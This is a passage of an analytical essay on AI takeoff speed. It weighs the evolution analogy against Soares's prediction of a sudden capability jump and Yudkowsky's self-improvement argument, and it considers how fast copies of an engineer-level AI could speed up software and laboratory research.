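The comparison with evolution doesn't support the claim that AI will outpace human designers merely because it is the next kind of designer. People gained foresight and a way to test designs without building them, and an AI would start with both. This weakens Soares's prediction of a sudden, broad jump even more, because that prediction relies more on the human precedent. The jump could still happen if developers have overlooked some simple change, or if they can't measure an ability they need to select for. Evidence for either possibility would have to come from how AI training works, and so far nobody has provided it.

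Yudkowsky's claim about self-improvement can still be made in a different form. Its main premise is that an AI could alter the machinery it thinks with, which people have never been able to do to any great extent. This would be true even if evolution had produced designs as quickly as engineers do. But the premise doesn't show that the improvements would build on one another for long, and we can't tell from the human record whether they would, because people have never had the chance to try.

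It is easier to defend the narrower claim that if an AI became as good as a strong human engineer, including at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, its owner could run many fast copies and combine what they learned. In software, where each attempt may take only seconds, these copies could plausibly outpace any human team by a wide margin. In a laboratory science, they could avoid many wasted experiments and keep skills that are now lost when people retire, but their lead would depend on how much of the work is waiting for cells, materials or patients.
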